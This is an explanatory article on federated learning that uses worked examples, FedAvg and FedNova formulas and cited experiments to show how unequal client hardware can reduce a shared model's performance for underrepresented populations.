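# Unequal client compute in federated learning and its effect on model performance for underrepresented populations

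## What is federated learning, and where does a client's computing power matter?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many people or organisations, without collecting the data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changed model. A coordinating computer, the server, combines the copies into a new shared model and sends it out again. Google researchers introduced the method for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). They intended it for tasks such as predicting the next word on a keyboard, where the training data would include every message and password a person types. Hospitals have a similar problem because US privacy law restricts how they share patient records (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues,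 *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, 2019), so researchers have often built medical models from one institution's patients at a time.

Because each client keeps its data, it also has to do the training on that data. In a data centre, one company buys the processors, and they are usually much alike. In federated learning, each client uses whatever machine it has, so a hospital with old computers or a person with a cheap phone may contribute less than the others, or nothing. The shared model may then work less well for the people whose data is missing.

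### One round with three hospitals

The standard method is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It works in rounds. Suppose three hospitals want a model that detects a disease in chest X-rays. Hospital A has 8,000 labelled images, Hospital B has 1,500 and Hospital C has 500 (all numbers in this example are invented).

The model is a long list of numbers called parameters. At the start of round $t$, the server sends the same parameters, $w_t$, to all three hospitals. Each hospital goes through its images in small batches, and after each batch it measures the model's error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Each adjustment is called a local step. A client with $n_k$ images that makes $E$ passes over them in batches of $b$ takes $E n_k / b$ local steps. With five passes and batches of 50, the hospitals take 800, 150 and 50 steps.

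Each hospital $k$ now has its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and uploads it. The server takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients and $n$ is the total number of images, 10,000, so the weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If a parameter starts the round at 1.00 and the hospitals return 1.20, 0.90 and 0.40, its new shared value is 0.80 × 1.20 + 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 1.115. Training on Hospital C's data lowered the parameter from 1.00 to 0.40, but this has little effect on the average because Hospital C's weight is only 0.05.

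These weights follow from the training goal, which is to minimize the average error over all the images, as if they were pooled. A hospital's weight therefore depends on how many images it holds, regardless of how many people depend on it. *Federated Learning* (Li, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2019) gives equal weight per client as the other natural choice. Equal weights would put the parameter at 0.833, below its starting value, so the choice of weights can reverse the direction in which the model moves.

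McMahan and colleagues averaged two small neural networks for recognising handwritten digits, number by number. The average performed very badly when the networks had started from different random values, but better than either network when they had started from the same values. This is why the server gives every client the same model at the start of each round.

If Hospital C does not report, the server averages what it has received. *Better Methods and Theory for Federated Learning* (Horváth, 2022) rescales the remaining weights in this case so that they add up to one. Hospital A then has a weight of 0.842 and Hospital B 0.158, and the parameter becomes 1.153. Training continues normally, and nothing in the new model indicates that a hospital is missing.

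### Where the hardware enters

In this example, Hospital A has a modern graphics processor, Hospital B has an older one, and Hospital C has an office computer with a slow connection. The model has 100 million parameters of four bytes each, so its size is 400 megabytes.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Weight in the average | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
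| Local steps | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| Seconds per step | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| Training time | 400 s | 150 s | 1,000 s |
| Upload time | 4 s | 40 s | 400 s |
| Total | 404 s | 190 s | 1,400 s |

A client has to be eligible for training before any of these times matter. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for Android phones. A phone is available for training only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as home wi-fi, and at the time Google installed the code only on phones with a recent Android version and at least 2 gigabytes of memory. The engineers noted that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection. To take part, a hospital instead has to run software compatible with everyone else's, convert its images and labels to a common format, and get approval to use the data, all of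 which requires staff.

The model also has to fit in the client's memory. Training takes more memory than using a model, because the computer must also hold the intermediate results of each batch. Developers usually fix the model's size before the first round, and Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, count this early decision among those that can shut out clients with few resources. If Hospital C's computer cannot hold the model, allowing more time for its 20-second steps will not help.

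Training time is the number of local steps multiplied by the time per step, so it depends on both the amount of data and the processor. Upload time depends on the size of the model and the connection speed, regardless of the amount of data. Hospital C has to send the same 400 megabytes as Hospital A, even though it has one-sixteenth as many images. For phones, McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less, which is what Hospital C has in the table.

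The last step is the reporting deadline. If the server closes the round after 15 minutes, it uses the updates from Hospitals A and B, but Hospital C's computer is still working and its work is wasted. A client that finishes later than the rest is called a straggler. Google's server keeps a time window open for reports, ignores phones that miss it, and abandons the round if too few report. It invites about 130% of the phones it needs to allow for these losses, a practice called over-selection. Avent and colleagues give the general rule that, to end up with $M$ reports when a fraction $d$ of the clients will fail or be late, the server should invite $M/(1-d)$. A server that needs 300 reports and expects to lose 23% invites 390. It can then close the round as soon as the 300th report arrives, so whether a phone's report counts depends on how fast it is compared with the other phones in the round.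 A phone that was fast enough last year may be too slow now because other people have bought faster ones.

Eligibility rules and memory limits can keep a client out of the entire training run. Speed and connection affect whether a client meets the deadline in each round, so one that finishes close to the deadline may be included in some rounds and miss others.

### Federations of hospitals and federations of phones

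Researchers call a federation of a few institutions cross-silo and a federation of very many phones or other devices cross-device. According to Avent and colleagues, a typical cross-silo federation has 2 to 100 clients. The server can identify each one, nearly all are available nearly all the time, and each can take part in every round. A cross-device federation may have up to ten billion clients, but only a fraction are available at any moment. The server selects between 50 and 5,000 for a round, and at least 5% of those can be expected to drop out. A given device will probably take part only once.

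Weak hardware therefore raises different problems in the two settings. Among millions of phones, the loss of one goes unnoticed, but it matters if the missing phones have something in common. Among three hospitals, the loss of one may remove a whole region, though the coordinators will know which hospital is missing and can call it or decide to wait. Avent and colleagues and Horváth both describe cross-silo clients as fairly well equipped, which is reasonable for banks and large medical centres. Whether this is also true of the hospitals one would most like to include is an empirical question, and much of the argument about hospitals depends on the answer.

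### Different machines and different data

System heterogeneity means differences between clients in processors, memory, network and battery. Data heterogeneity, which Li and colleagues call statistical heterogeneity, means differences in the amount, type and distribution of their data. In the example, Hospital C's 20 seconds per step are part of system heterogeneity. Its 500 images are part of data heterogeneity, as is whatever made its parameter come back at 0.40 when Hospital A's came back at 1.20.

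The effects of a client's computing power and its amount of data are easy to confuse, because both affect how long the client takes. If Hospital A trained on its 8,000 images using Hospital C's computer, the training alone would take 16,000 seconds, or nearly four and a half hours. Hospital A, which has the most data, would then be the straggler. Avent and colleagues saw the same ambiguity in phones. A server that favours quick responses may favour people with new phones, but it may also favour people who rarely use the app and so have little data to train on. Researchers therefore need to check before assuming that a slow client is a poor one.

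Weak hardware harms a population only when clients' data also differ (data heterogeneity). If Hospital C's patients and images were just like those of the other two hospitals, losing them would reduce the training data by 5% and have little other effect on the model.

### Waiting for everyone, or not

Hospital C's outcome depended on the server closing the round. In synchronous training, the kind described so far, the server collects one batch of updates and averages them before starting the next round. It can wait for the slowest client, which holds everyone to Hospital C's pace, or it can set a deadline and leave Hospital C out. Bonawitz and colleagues chose synchronous rounds for Google's phones partly for privacy, because some protections need a fixed group of devices. One of these is secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual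 update.

In asynchronous training, clients upload their updates whenever they finish, with no deadline. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system at Meta, which uses a method from *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021). The server updates the shared model each time it has received a set number of uploads, called the aggregation goal. By the time a slow client uploads, the shared model has changed since that client started training, so its update is stale. Huba and colleagues measure staleness as the number of model versions in between, and the server gives stale updates a lower weight.

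In the three-hospital example, suppose the aggregation goal is two and each hospital fetches the latest model and starts again as soon as it has uploaded. When Hospital C delivers its first update, after 1,400 seconds, Hospital B has delivered seven and Hospital A three. The server is on its fifth new version, so Hospital C's update has a staleness of five. The server discounts the update for staleness, and the update already has a small weight because Hospital C's dataset is small. Being included this way is better for Hospital C than being excluded, but it supplies only one of the eleven updates.

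*Modular Federated Learning* (2025) lists one compromise, a semi-synchronous scheme in which every client trains until a set time. A slow client then submits an update based on fewer local steps instead of submitting nothing.

### Fair to hospitals, fair to patients

A phone's owner both supplies the data and is affected by the resulting model. In a hospital federation, as Taik and colleagues stress, the hospital is the client but the patients bear the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. "Fair" can therefore mean two different things.

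Client fairness means that the model performs about equally well for every client. Researchers usually measure it by the variance of accuracy across clients, as in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019), and count a smaller variance as fairer. Some look at the worst-served client instead. The terms vary between papers, which can easily mislead readers. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses "client-level fairness" for an equal chance to take part in training, and calls equal performance "performance distribution fairness". Taking part in training does not guarantee that the model will perform well for a client.

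Group fairness means that the model performs about equally well for demographic groups, whichever client holds their data. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, work with a version known as equalized odds. Write $Y$ for a patient's true condition, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer and $G$ for the group, 0 or 1. The model is fair to within $\varepsilon$ if, for every condition $y$,

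$$\left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y,\, G=1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y,\, G=0)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

This means that patients with the same condition should have nearly the same chance of a correct answer in both groups. Duan and colleagues call this global fairness when it holds over all patients together, and local fairness when it holds within each hospital.

A model can satisfy client fairness perfectly and still fail this test badly. The table below, again with invented numbers, shows how many patients the model detects in a group who all have the disease. One in five patients at each hospital belongs to a minority.

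| | Majority detected | Minority detected | All detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 608 of 640 (95%) | 112 of 160 (70%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Hospital B | 152 of 160 (95%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Hospital C | 76 of 80 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Together | 836 of 880 (95%) | 154 of 220 (70%) | 990 of 1,100 (90%) |

The model scores 90% at every hospital, so the variance between clients is zero. Yet it misses 30% of sick minority patients and 5% of other sick patients. A better computer for Hospital C would probably do little to narrow this gap, since minority patients fare just as badly at Hospital A, which has the best computer.

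The opposite pattern is also possible. Suppose a model detects 95% of cases at Hospital A and 70% at Hospital C, with no difference between the groups inside either hospital. If nine in ten majority patients go to Hospital A and nine in ten minority patients go to Hospital C, the model detects 92.5% of majority cases overall and 72.5% of minority cases. Each hospital would find no gap among its own patients. *pFedFair* (2025) notes that local and overall results can also differ for demographic parity, which compares how often the model gives each group a positive result. In this second pattern, a group's results depend on how well the model performs at the clients that serve most of its members, so unequal hardware could plausibly harm the group.

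Distinguishing the two patterns requires results for each group within each hospital, not just each hospital's overall accuracy. Taik and colleagues point out that the server typically has no access to these breakdowns.

### The claims to test

The concern about unequal computing power is an argument in four steps.

1. Clients differ in the resources they can put into training.
2. These differences go with population, so that some groups' data sit mainly with low-resource clients.
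3. Training then gives those groups too little weight.
4. The finished model performs worse for them because of it.

In the third step, "too little" means that a population's share of the effective training signal is smaller than its share of the people the model is for. Such a population is underrepresented. Suppose the people around Hospital C are 20% of those who will depend on the model. Their hospital has 5% of the weight when it reports on time and none when it doesn't, so they are underrepresented in both cases.

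Several of the works above make parts of this argument, nearly always tentatively. Avent and colleagues suggested that faster processors could correlate with newer phones and therefore with wealth, and that attendance at a particular hospital could correlate with ethnicity or income. Li and colleagues gave the example of devices in remote areas that drop out because of poor connections. Horváth similarly remarked that a device's memory and speed could reveal something about its owner. These are good reasons to look for an effect, but they don't establish how large it is or whether it exists in a given federation.

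Each step can fail separately. The slow clients may be those with the most data rather than the poor ones. The server may wait for slow clients, or other hospitals may have plenty of data from the same kind of patient. The disease may look alike in everyone, so a model trained mostly on one group may also do well on another. The fourth step can appear to hold even when the first three have failed, because a model can serve a minority badly for reasons unrelated to hardware, such as poor labels or a group that is rare everywhere. A gap between demographic groups in a federated model is therefore weak evidence that computing power caused it. An experiment that slows down some clients and finds that their accuracy falls is evidence about the effect of hardware, but it is evidence about a population only if that population's data really are on the slow machines.

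## How does unequal compute change what the shared model learns?

A client with weak hardware can lose influence over the shared model in five ways. A hardware requirement may exclude it from training. The server may close the round before the client's update arrives. The client may complete fewer local steps than the others in the same time, upload less often in an asynchronous system, or train only part of the model because the whole does not fit in its memory. A client that takes fewer steps or trains a smaller part still reports in every round, so a list of participants would not show its reduced influence.

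A model with a single parameter, $w$, is enough to work out the effects. Client 1's data fit best at $w = 0$ and client 2's at $w = 1$. The loss, which is the error that training reduces, grows with the distance from these values:

$$F_1(w) = \frac{(w-0)^2}{2}, \qquad F_2(w) = \frac{(w-1)^2}{2}$$

The two clients count equally, so the fair optimum is the value of $w$ that minimizes their average loss. This is $w = 0.5$, where each client has a loss of 0.125. Client 2 has the slow machine, so its loss represents how badly the finished model serves people whose data are on slow machines.

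Each local step moves $w$ against the slope (gradient) of the client's loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. In this example the slope is the distance from the client's own best value, so with $\eta = 0.1$ each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance. After $\tau$ steps a client has closed a fraction $1 - 0.9^{\tau}$ of its starting distance, which is 65.1% for ten steps and 27.1% for three. If both clients take the same number of steps and both report in every round, their changes cancel at $w = 0.5$.

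### Exclusion by a hardware rule

If client 2's machine fails the eligibility rule, client 1 trains alone, and each round moves $w$ closer to 0. As training continues, client 1's loss falls toward zero and client 2's rises toward 0.5, four times its fair value.

Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, separates this kind of exclusion from missed rounds. A client must first enrol, which depends on such things as its device, software and region, and must then take part in a given round, which also depends on its battery and network at the time. Its chance of counting in a round is the product of the two:

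$$p = \pi^{\text{enrol}} \times \pi^{\text{part}}$$

Suppose 40% of a country's older phones meet the hardware rule, and an enrolled older phone reports in half the rounds. The chance that a given older phone reports in a given round is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The server can estimate the 0.5 from its own logs, but not the 0.4, because phones that never enrolled do not appear in the logs.

A server that corrects only for missed rounds therefore trains for the wrong population. Morishita proves that, for strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, this leaves an error on the order of $\epsilon^2 G^2 / \mu$, which more rounds do not remove. Here $\epsilon$ is the relative error in the clients' weights, $G$ measures how much their gradients differ, and $\mu$ is the curvature of the loss. In simulations with a simple classifier, correcting for participation alone did better than plain FedAvg, but both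 moved further from the correct solution as enrolment became more skewed.

Correcting for enrolment as well means dividing each client's update by its full chance of inclusion, so that one older phone represents the others like it. This works only if every relevant type of client has some chance of inclusion. Client 2's chance is zero, so there is no update to weight.

Bonawitz and colleagues at Google knew that their rules for phones might have this effect. They relied on live comparisons of the finished models to detect it, and reported in 2019 that they had not seen a problem in practice. Such comparisons would reveal a model that was worse overall but could easily miss harm to a small group. In *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026), for instance, removing the weakest devices from training reduced the fairness score by 16.23%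 but left accuracy largely unchanged.

### Missing the deadline

Now suppose that client 2 is eligible but meets the deadline in only half of the rounds, and that both clients take the same number of local steps. Each client has half the weight when both report, and client 1 has all of it when client 2 is late. Client 2's average weight is therefore 0.25, and $w$ moves up and down around 0.25 instead of 0.5. At $w = 0.25$, client 1's loss is 0.031 and client 2's is 0.281.

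Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025), in *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, prove a general version of this for convex losses. They study a server that takes a plain average of whatever arrives and knows nothing about how often each client is available. If $q(A)$ is the probability that exactly the set of clients $A$ reports, the long-run weight of client $i$ is

$$p_i = \sum_{A \,:\, i \in A} \frac{q(A)}{|A|}$$

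The model converges to the minimum of the losses weighted in this way, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The clients' availability therefore affects which model training converges to.

Whether FedAvg succeeds when clients participate unequally depends on the goal. Rahimi and Kalogerias regard the availability-weighted loss, which gives more weight to clients that are available more often, as FedAvg's natural objective, and they judge methods by it. In their experiments, ten of 100 clients were sampled each round, and the first client's sampling weight was about 20,000 times the last one's. Plain averaging beat a common weighted variant on the availability-weighted loss, but that is little evidence of how well the model served clients who rarely took part.

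Leaving clients out of a round is harmless in the long run if the choice is random. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition*, analyse a server that picks $S$ of $n$ clients uniformly at random, with the same number of local steps for each. They prove that, with suitably shrinking learning rates, the gradient of the true average loss goes to zero, and they need no limit on how much the clients' gradients differ. Sampling adds an error in proportion to

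$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{ST} \cdot \frac{n-S}{n-1}}$$

which falls as the number of rounds grows and is zero when everyone takes part. If the server tossed a coin each round to choose between clients 1 and 2, training would take longer but would still end at 0.5. A deadline breaks the assumption of uniform sampling, because the faster machine gets in more often. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026), which concerns clients that can choose to leave, has a compatible result. Its method converges only to the neighbourhood of a solution, and the part of the error due to weighting disappears when all clients participate and the weights match the intended ones.

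Phones in a real system are far from a random sample of this kind. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, give figures for a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. Another 6.5 million received at least one task but never finished one, for example because they no longer met the conditions for training. A slow phone needs longer for each task and so is presumably interrupted more often, but Daly and colleagues give no breakdown by type of phone. The remaining 20.5 million, most of the phones that did not contribute, never received a task, which has more to do with when they were available than with their processors.

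Waiting for absent clients removes the bias but slows training. According to *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability* (2021), the speed of FedAvg then depends on the least available device. The paper's method, MIFA, reuses the last update from each absent device, so its speed depends on average availability instead. The analysis assumes that every device responds in the first round, because the server would otherwise have no update to reuse for a missing device.

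The server can also compensate by giving more weight to updates from clients that report less often. *FLOSS* (2025) treats both late clients and people who opt out as missing data, like people who do not answer a survey. If the server counts client 2's update double whenever it arrives, the long-run average of $w$ returns to 0.5. To choose that weight, the server needs a good estimate of how often client 2 reports. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (2024) adds that the usual analyses assume participation is independent across rounds, when in practice it often depends on earlier rounds.

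The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests checking for bias by comparing how often different devices contribute. In an unbiased system, the expected rate would be the same for every device. This check would detect exclusion and missed deadlines, but it would show no bias in the next case, where client 2 reports every time.

### Fewer local steps

Instead of discarding a slow client's work, the server can accept whatever the client has finished. Suppose that when the round closes, client 1 has taken ten local steps and client 2 has taken three. Starting from the shared value $w$, they return

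$$w_1 = 0.9^{10}\, w = 0.349\,w, \qquad w_2 = 1 - 0.9^{3}(1 - w) = 0.271 + 0.729\,w$$

FedAvg gives each of them half the weight, so the new shared value is $0.1355 + 0.539\,w$. Training settles where the new value equals the old one, at

$$w = \frac{0.1355}{1 - 0.539} = 0.294$$

Client 1's loss is then 0.043 and client 2's is 0.249, which is about twice the fair value. Both clients took part in every round with equal weight, and more rounds would not change these losses.

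Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, worked out the general rule. Let $p_i$ be the weight that the server gives client $i$, and $\tau_i$ the number of local steps it takes. If the learning rate is small, the model hardly moves within a round, so every step that a client takes has nearly the same gradient, $\nabla F_i(w)$. The client's total change is then about

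$$\Delta_i \approx -\eta\, \tau_i\, \nabla F_i(w)$$

The server averages these changes:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \sum_i p_i \Delta_i \approx -\eta \sum_i p_i \tau_i \nabla F_i(w_t)$$

This is an ordinary training step on a different objective, in which client $i$ has the weight

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i \tau_i}{\sum_j p_j \tau_j}$$

Each client's effective weight now depends on how many steps it takes, so FedAvg minimizes a different loss from the one intended. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this objective inconsistency. In the example, the effective weights are 10/13 and 3/13 instead of one half each, and the corresponding minimum is at $w = 3/13 \approx 0.231$.

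The exact answer at a learning rate of 0.1 was 0.294, which is somewhat more favorable to client 2. This is because client 1's steps get shorter as it approaches its own best value during the round, so ten steps have less than ten times the effect of one. Lowering the learning rate removes this advantage for client 2 and increases the bias.

In the three-hospital example, this effect penalizes the small hospital twice, through its lower weight and its fewer steps. Hospitals A, B and C had weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, and took 800, 150 and 50 steps. In the limit of a small learning rate, their effective weights are 96.2%, 3.4% and 0.4%. Hospital C's share falls purely because it has few images.

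Hardware comes in if the server instead lets every hospital train for a fixed time, going over its images as often as it can. In 400 seconds Hospital A takes 800 steps, Hospital B takes 400 and Hospital C takes 20, and Hospital C's effective weight is 0.14%. If Hospital C had Hospital A's computer, it would also take 800 steps, and its weight would be 5.4%. With the same patients and the same images, the computer makes a difference of nearly forty times. (These are limiting values. With hundreds of steps at a realistic learning rate, the shortening of later steps would reduce the distortion.)

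Neural networks have no simple formula for the point where training settles, but Wang, Liu and colleagues bound the error that remains. However long training continues, the squared gradient of the intended objective can stay at a level of the order of $\chi^2 \kappa^2$, where

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(p_i - \tilde p_i)^2}{\tilde p_i}$$

measures how far the effective weights are from the intended ones, and $\kappa^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients disagree. They also construct a case in which an error of this order does remain, so it is more than a weakness of the proof. In the two-client example $\chi^2$ is 0.408 and the disagreement at $w = 0.231$ is 0.178. Their product, 0.072, is exactly the squared slope of the fair objective at that point.

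### FedNova's correction

The obvious cure is to require the same number of steps from everyone, which puts $w$ back at 0.5 but leaves client 1 idle for much of each round. FedNova, the method that Wang, Liu and colleagues propose, lets the fast client keep working. The server divides each client's change by its number of steps before averaging, and then multiplies the result by the average number of steps so that the model still moves at about the usual pace:

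$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \Big(\sum_j p_j \tau_j\Big) \sum_i p_i \frac{\Delta_i}{\tau_i}$$

In the example, client 1's change per step is $0.0651\,w$ towards 0, and client 2's is $0.0903\,(1-w)$ towards 1. The two changes balance at $w = 0.581$, where the loss is 0.169 for client 1 and 0.088 for client 2. The correction therefore goes slightly too far and favours client 2, the slow client.

The shortening of steps is again responsible. Starting from $w = 0.5$, client 1's first step covers a distance of 0.050 and its tenth covers only 0.019, for an average of 0.033. Client 2 stops after three steps, while its steps are still long, and averages 0.045. Dividing by the number of steps treats them all as equally long, which understates client 1's pull. With a smaller learning rate the steps are more alike and the error fades:

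| Learning rate | FedAvg settles at | FedNova settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.581 |
| 0.01 | 0.237 | 0.509 |
| 0.001 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Limit | 0.231 | 0.5 |

This agrees with the paper's guarantee for FedNova, which assumes a smaller learning rate when training runs for more total rounds. The claim that FedNova eliminates objective inconsistency is correct under that assumption, but at a fixed learning rate some bias can remain in either direction.

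Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided very unevenly among 16 simulated clients. The clients took between 16 and 408 local steps per round. After 100 rounds, FedAvg classified 60.7% of the test images correctly and FedNova 66.3%. When the number of passes over the data also varied at random, the figures were 64.2% and 73.2%. FedNova's advantage disappeared when clients used variance reduction, which corrects each client's steps for the difference between its gradient and the others'; both methods then reached 74.7%. These results show that uneven local work can lower accuracy by several points. However, the researchers measured accuracy on one common test set, so it is unclear whether the clients with the fewest steps gained the most. Much of the variation in steps also came from differences in dataset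 size rather than processor speed.

Horváth later proposed another way to remove objective inconsistency, called FedShuffle.

### Less frequent uploads

Asynchronous training has no deadline, so client 2 can finish all its local steps. Suppose both clients take the same number of steps per upload, but client 1 uploads ten times while client 2 uploads three times. The server applies each update on arrival. With a small learning rate, $w$ settles near 3/13 (0.231), as it did when client 2 took three steps to client 1's ten. In both cases, client 2 does three-tenths as much training as client 1 in a given time and has three-tenths as much influence on $w$.

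Discounting stale updates lowers the balance point further. If the server halves the weight of client 2's updates because they are stale, the balance point moves to 1.5/11.5 = 0.130, and client 2's loss rises to 0.378. The discount is meant to protect the model from outdated information, but it mostly harms slow clients.

*Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect heterogeneity amplification. It splits the error in each server update into three parts: noise from training on small batches, delay from using old versions of the model, and bias from including only some of the clients. Collecting several uploads in a buffer before each update, as Meta's system does, doesn't remove the bias, because fast clients still fill most of the buffer. The bias disappears if the server keeps the latest gradient from every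 client and averages all of them at each update, which would bring $w$ back to 0.5 in the example. The analysis assumes an upper limit on each client's delay, so it doesn't cover clients that never upload.

### Training only part of the model

If client 2 doesn't have enough memory for the whole model, the server can send it a sub-model. To show the effect, suppose the model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and each client's loss is again half the sum of the squared distances from its optimum. Client 1's optimum is 0 for both parameters, and client 2's is 1 for both. The fair optimum is 0.5 for both, which gives each client a loss of 0.25.

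Client 2 can train only $u$, so client 1 alone determines $v$. When both clients take the same number of steps, $u$ settles at 0.5 and $v$ goes to 0, which gives client 1 a loss of 0.125 and client 2 a loss of 0.625. Client 2 reports in every round, but it has no more influence on $v$ than if a hardware rule had excluded it.

The choice of sub-model therefore matters. If the server alternates, so that client 2 trains $u$ in one round and $v$ in the next, each parameter receives client 2's update half the time and settles around 0.25. Client 2's loss is then about 0.56, a little better than 0.625 but still more than twice the fair value. Published methods choose sub-models in more elaborate ways. Ordered dropout, which Horváth describes, uses nested sub-models, so the weakest clients always train the same core. *Reducing Impacts of System Heterogeneity in Federated Learning using Weight Update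 Magnitudes* (2022) instead gives slow clients only the neurons that are still changing by more than a threshold. In a real network the parts also depend on each other, so training the core on client 2's data changes the input to the rest of the network. The two-parameter example leaves this out, so it may overstate or understate the damage.

### When unequal compute does no harm

If client 2's data also fit best at $w = 0$, the shared model ends at 0 and client 2 loses nothing, whether it takes ten steps, three or none. This is the case in the error bound above where the clients' gradients agree and $\kappa^2$ is zero.

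It may be enough for some well-equipped client to have data like client 2's, even if other clients' data differ. If a third client has a fast machine and a best value of 1, excluding client 2 moves the model to 0.5 instead of 0, because the third client represents the same population. The fair value with three equally weighted clients would be 2/3, so the exclusion still disadvantages this population, but much less than before.

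Unequal compute can also be harmless when the populations differ but one model can fit both. Suppose that client 1's loss depends only on $u$ and is lowest at $u = 0$, while client 2's loss depends only on $v$ and is lowest at $v = 1$. The point $u = 0$, $v = 1$ minimizes both losses, so it also minimizes their weighted sum for any positive weights. Similarly, a large neural network can have room for the patterns of several groups. A keyboard model, for example, can learn the vocabulary of two dialects. But the dialects conflict when their speakers continue the same phrase differently, because the model can rank only one word first.

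Even in this favourable case, the slow client's parameter, $v$, takes longer to converge. Suppose training starts at $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, so that both parameters are a distance of 1 from their best values, and client 1 again takes ten steps per round while client 2 takes three. After ten rounds of FedAvg, $u$ is within 0.02 of its target and $v$ is still 0.23 away. After thirty rounds, $v$ is within about 0.01. Developers who stop training when the average loss levels off may therefore stop before $v$ has converged. If a hardware rule excludes client 2, no client trains $v$, so it stays at 0 and client 2's loss stays at 0.5.

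## What have experiments on phones and other devices measured?

In the two-client example, the slow client's data differed from the fast client's by design. In the first large experiments with phones, in 2020 and 2021, researchers knew how fast real phones were and when they were available, but mostly paired them with data at random. Their results therefore show how unequal devices affect a model as a whole. In 2022, researchers at Meta showed that data can differ with the type of phone, and that this changes which users the model performs worse for.

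### A simulation with 136,000 phones

In *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used records from a keyboard app on 136,000 phones, mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America. For one week from 31 January 2020, the app logged when each phone was idle, charging and on wi-fi, the usual conditions for training. To estimate speed, the researchers timed training on three phone models and matched the more than a thousand other models to these three. They measured connection speeds on the phones of 30 volunteers.

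The training took place in a simulator, which gave each client a dataset, then an availability record and a speed picked at random. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with every phone equally fast and always available. The four tasks were recognising handwritten characters, classifying photographs of celebrities, and predicting the next word in Reddit comments and in text from the keyboard app.

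Under realistic conditions, training took 1.15 to 2.32 times as long as under ideal conditions, with an average of 1.74. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.5% to 4% on the three public datasets and 9.2% on the keyboard text. These losses are relative to accuracy under ideal conditions, where the keyboard model predicted only 8% to 10% of words correctly. In one comparison, its accuracy fell from 8.15% to 7.47%, or about seven fewer correct predictions per thousand words.

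Slow hardware accounted for little of the lost accuracy. On the keyboard text, differences in availability lowered accuracy by 9.5% and differences in hardware by 0.4%, even though hardware caused 14% of the selected phones to miss their uploads and availability only 2.5%. Losing the slow phones' uploads had little effect on accuracy here, presumably because their data were much like everyone else's. Uneven availability concentrated the training on fewer phones. With both kinds of difference present, the most active 30% of phones did 81% of the computation, and more than 30% had never taken part by the time the model reached its target accuracy.

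Yang and colleagues also report that these conditions reduced fairness, but their accuracy figures for plain FedAvg hardly show this. On handwritten characters, the client at the tenth percentile had an accuracy of 61.1% under both ideal and realistic conditions. Accuracy varied slightly less across clients under realistic conditions, even though participation was very uneven.

Random pairing could explain this. The researchers checked its effect for the keyboard app, where they had both text and availability records from the same population of users. Restoring the true pairing made little difference to overall accuracy, but a small group can lose accuracy without changing the overall figure much, and the researchers did not compare types of phone in this check.

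### Average accuracy and Jain's index

*On the Impact of Device and Behavioral Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Abdelmoniem, Ho and colleagues, 2021) used the same simulator and availability records to test about 1,500 combinations of settings on five benchmark tasks. It compared ideal conditions with unequal devices, uneven availability, and both together. With both, average accuracy was below 88% of the baseline in half of the experiments, and in some the model failed to learn at all.

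To measure client fairness they used Jain's index, which network engineers use to check whether connections get similar shares of bandwidth. For $N$ clients with accuracies $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_{i} x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_{i} x_i^2}$$

The index is 1 if all clients have the same accuracy, and $1/N$ if the model works for one client and fails completely for the rest. For three clients with accuracies of 90%, 90% and 60%,

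$$J = \frac{(0.9+0.9+0.6)^2}{3\,(0.81+0.81+0.36)} = \frac{5.76}{5.94} = 0.97$$

So one client's accuracy can be 30 points below the others' while the index stays close to 1. Halving all three accuracies would also leave the index at 0.97, because it depends only on their proportions, so it has to be read together with the average accuracy.

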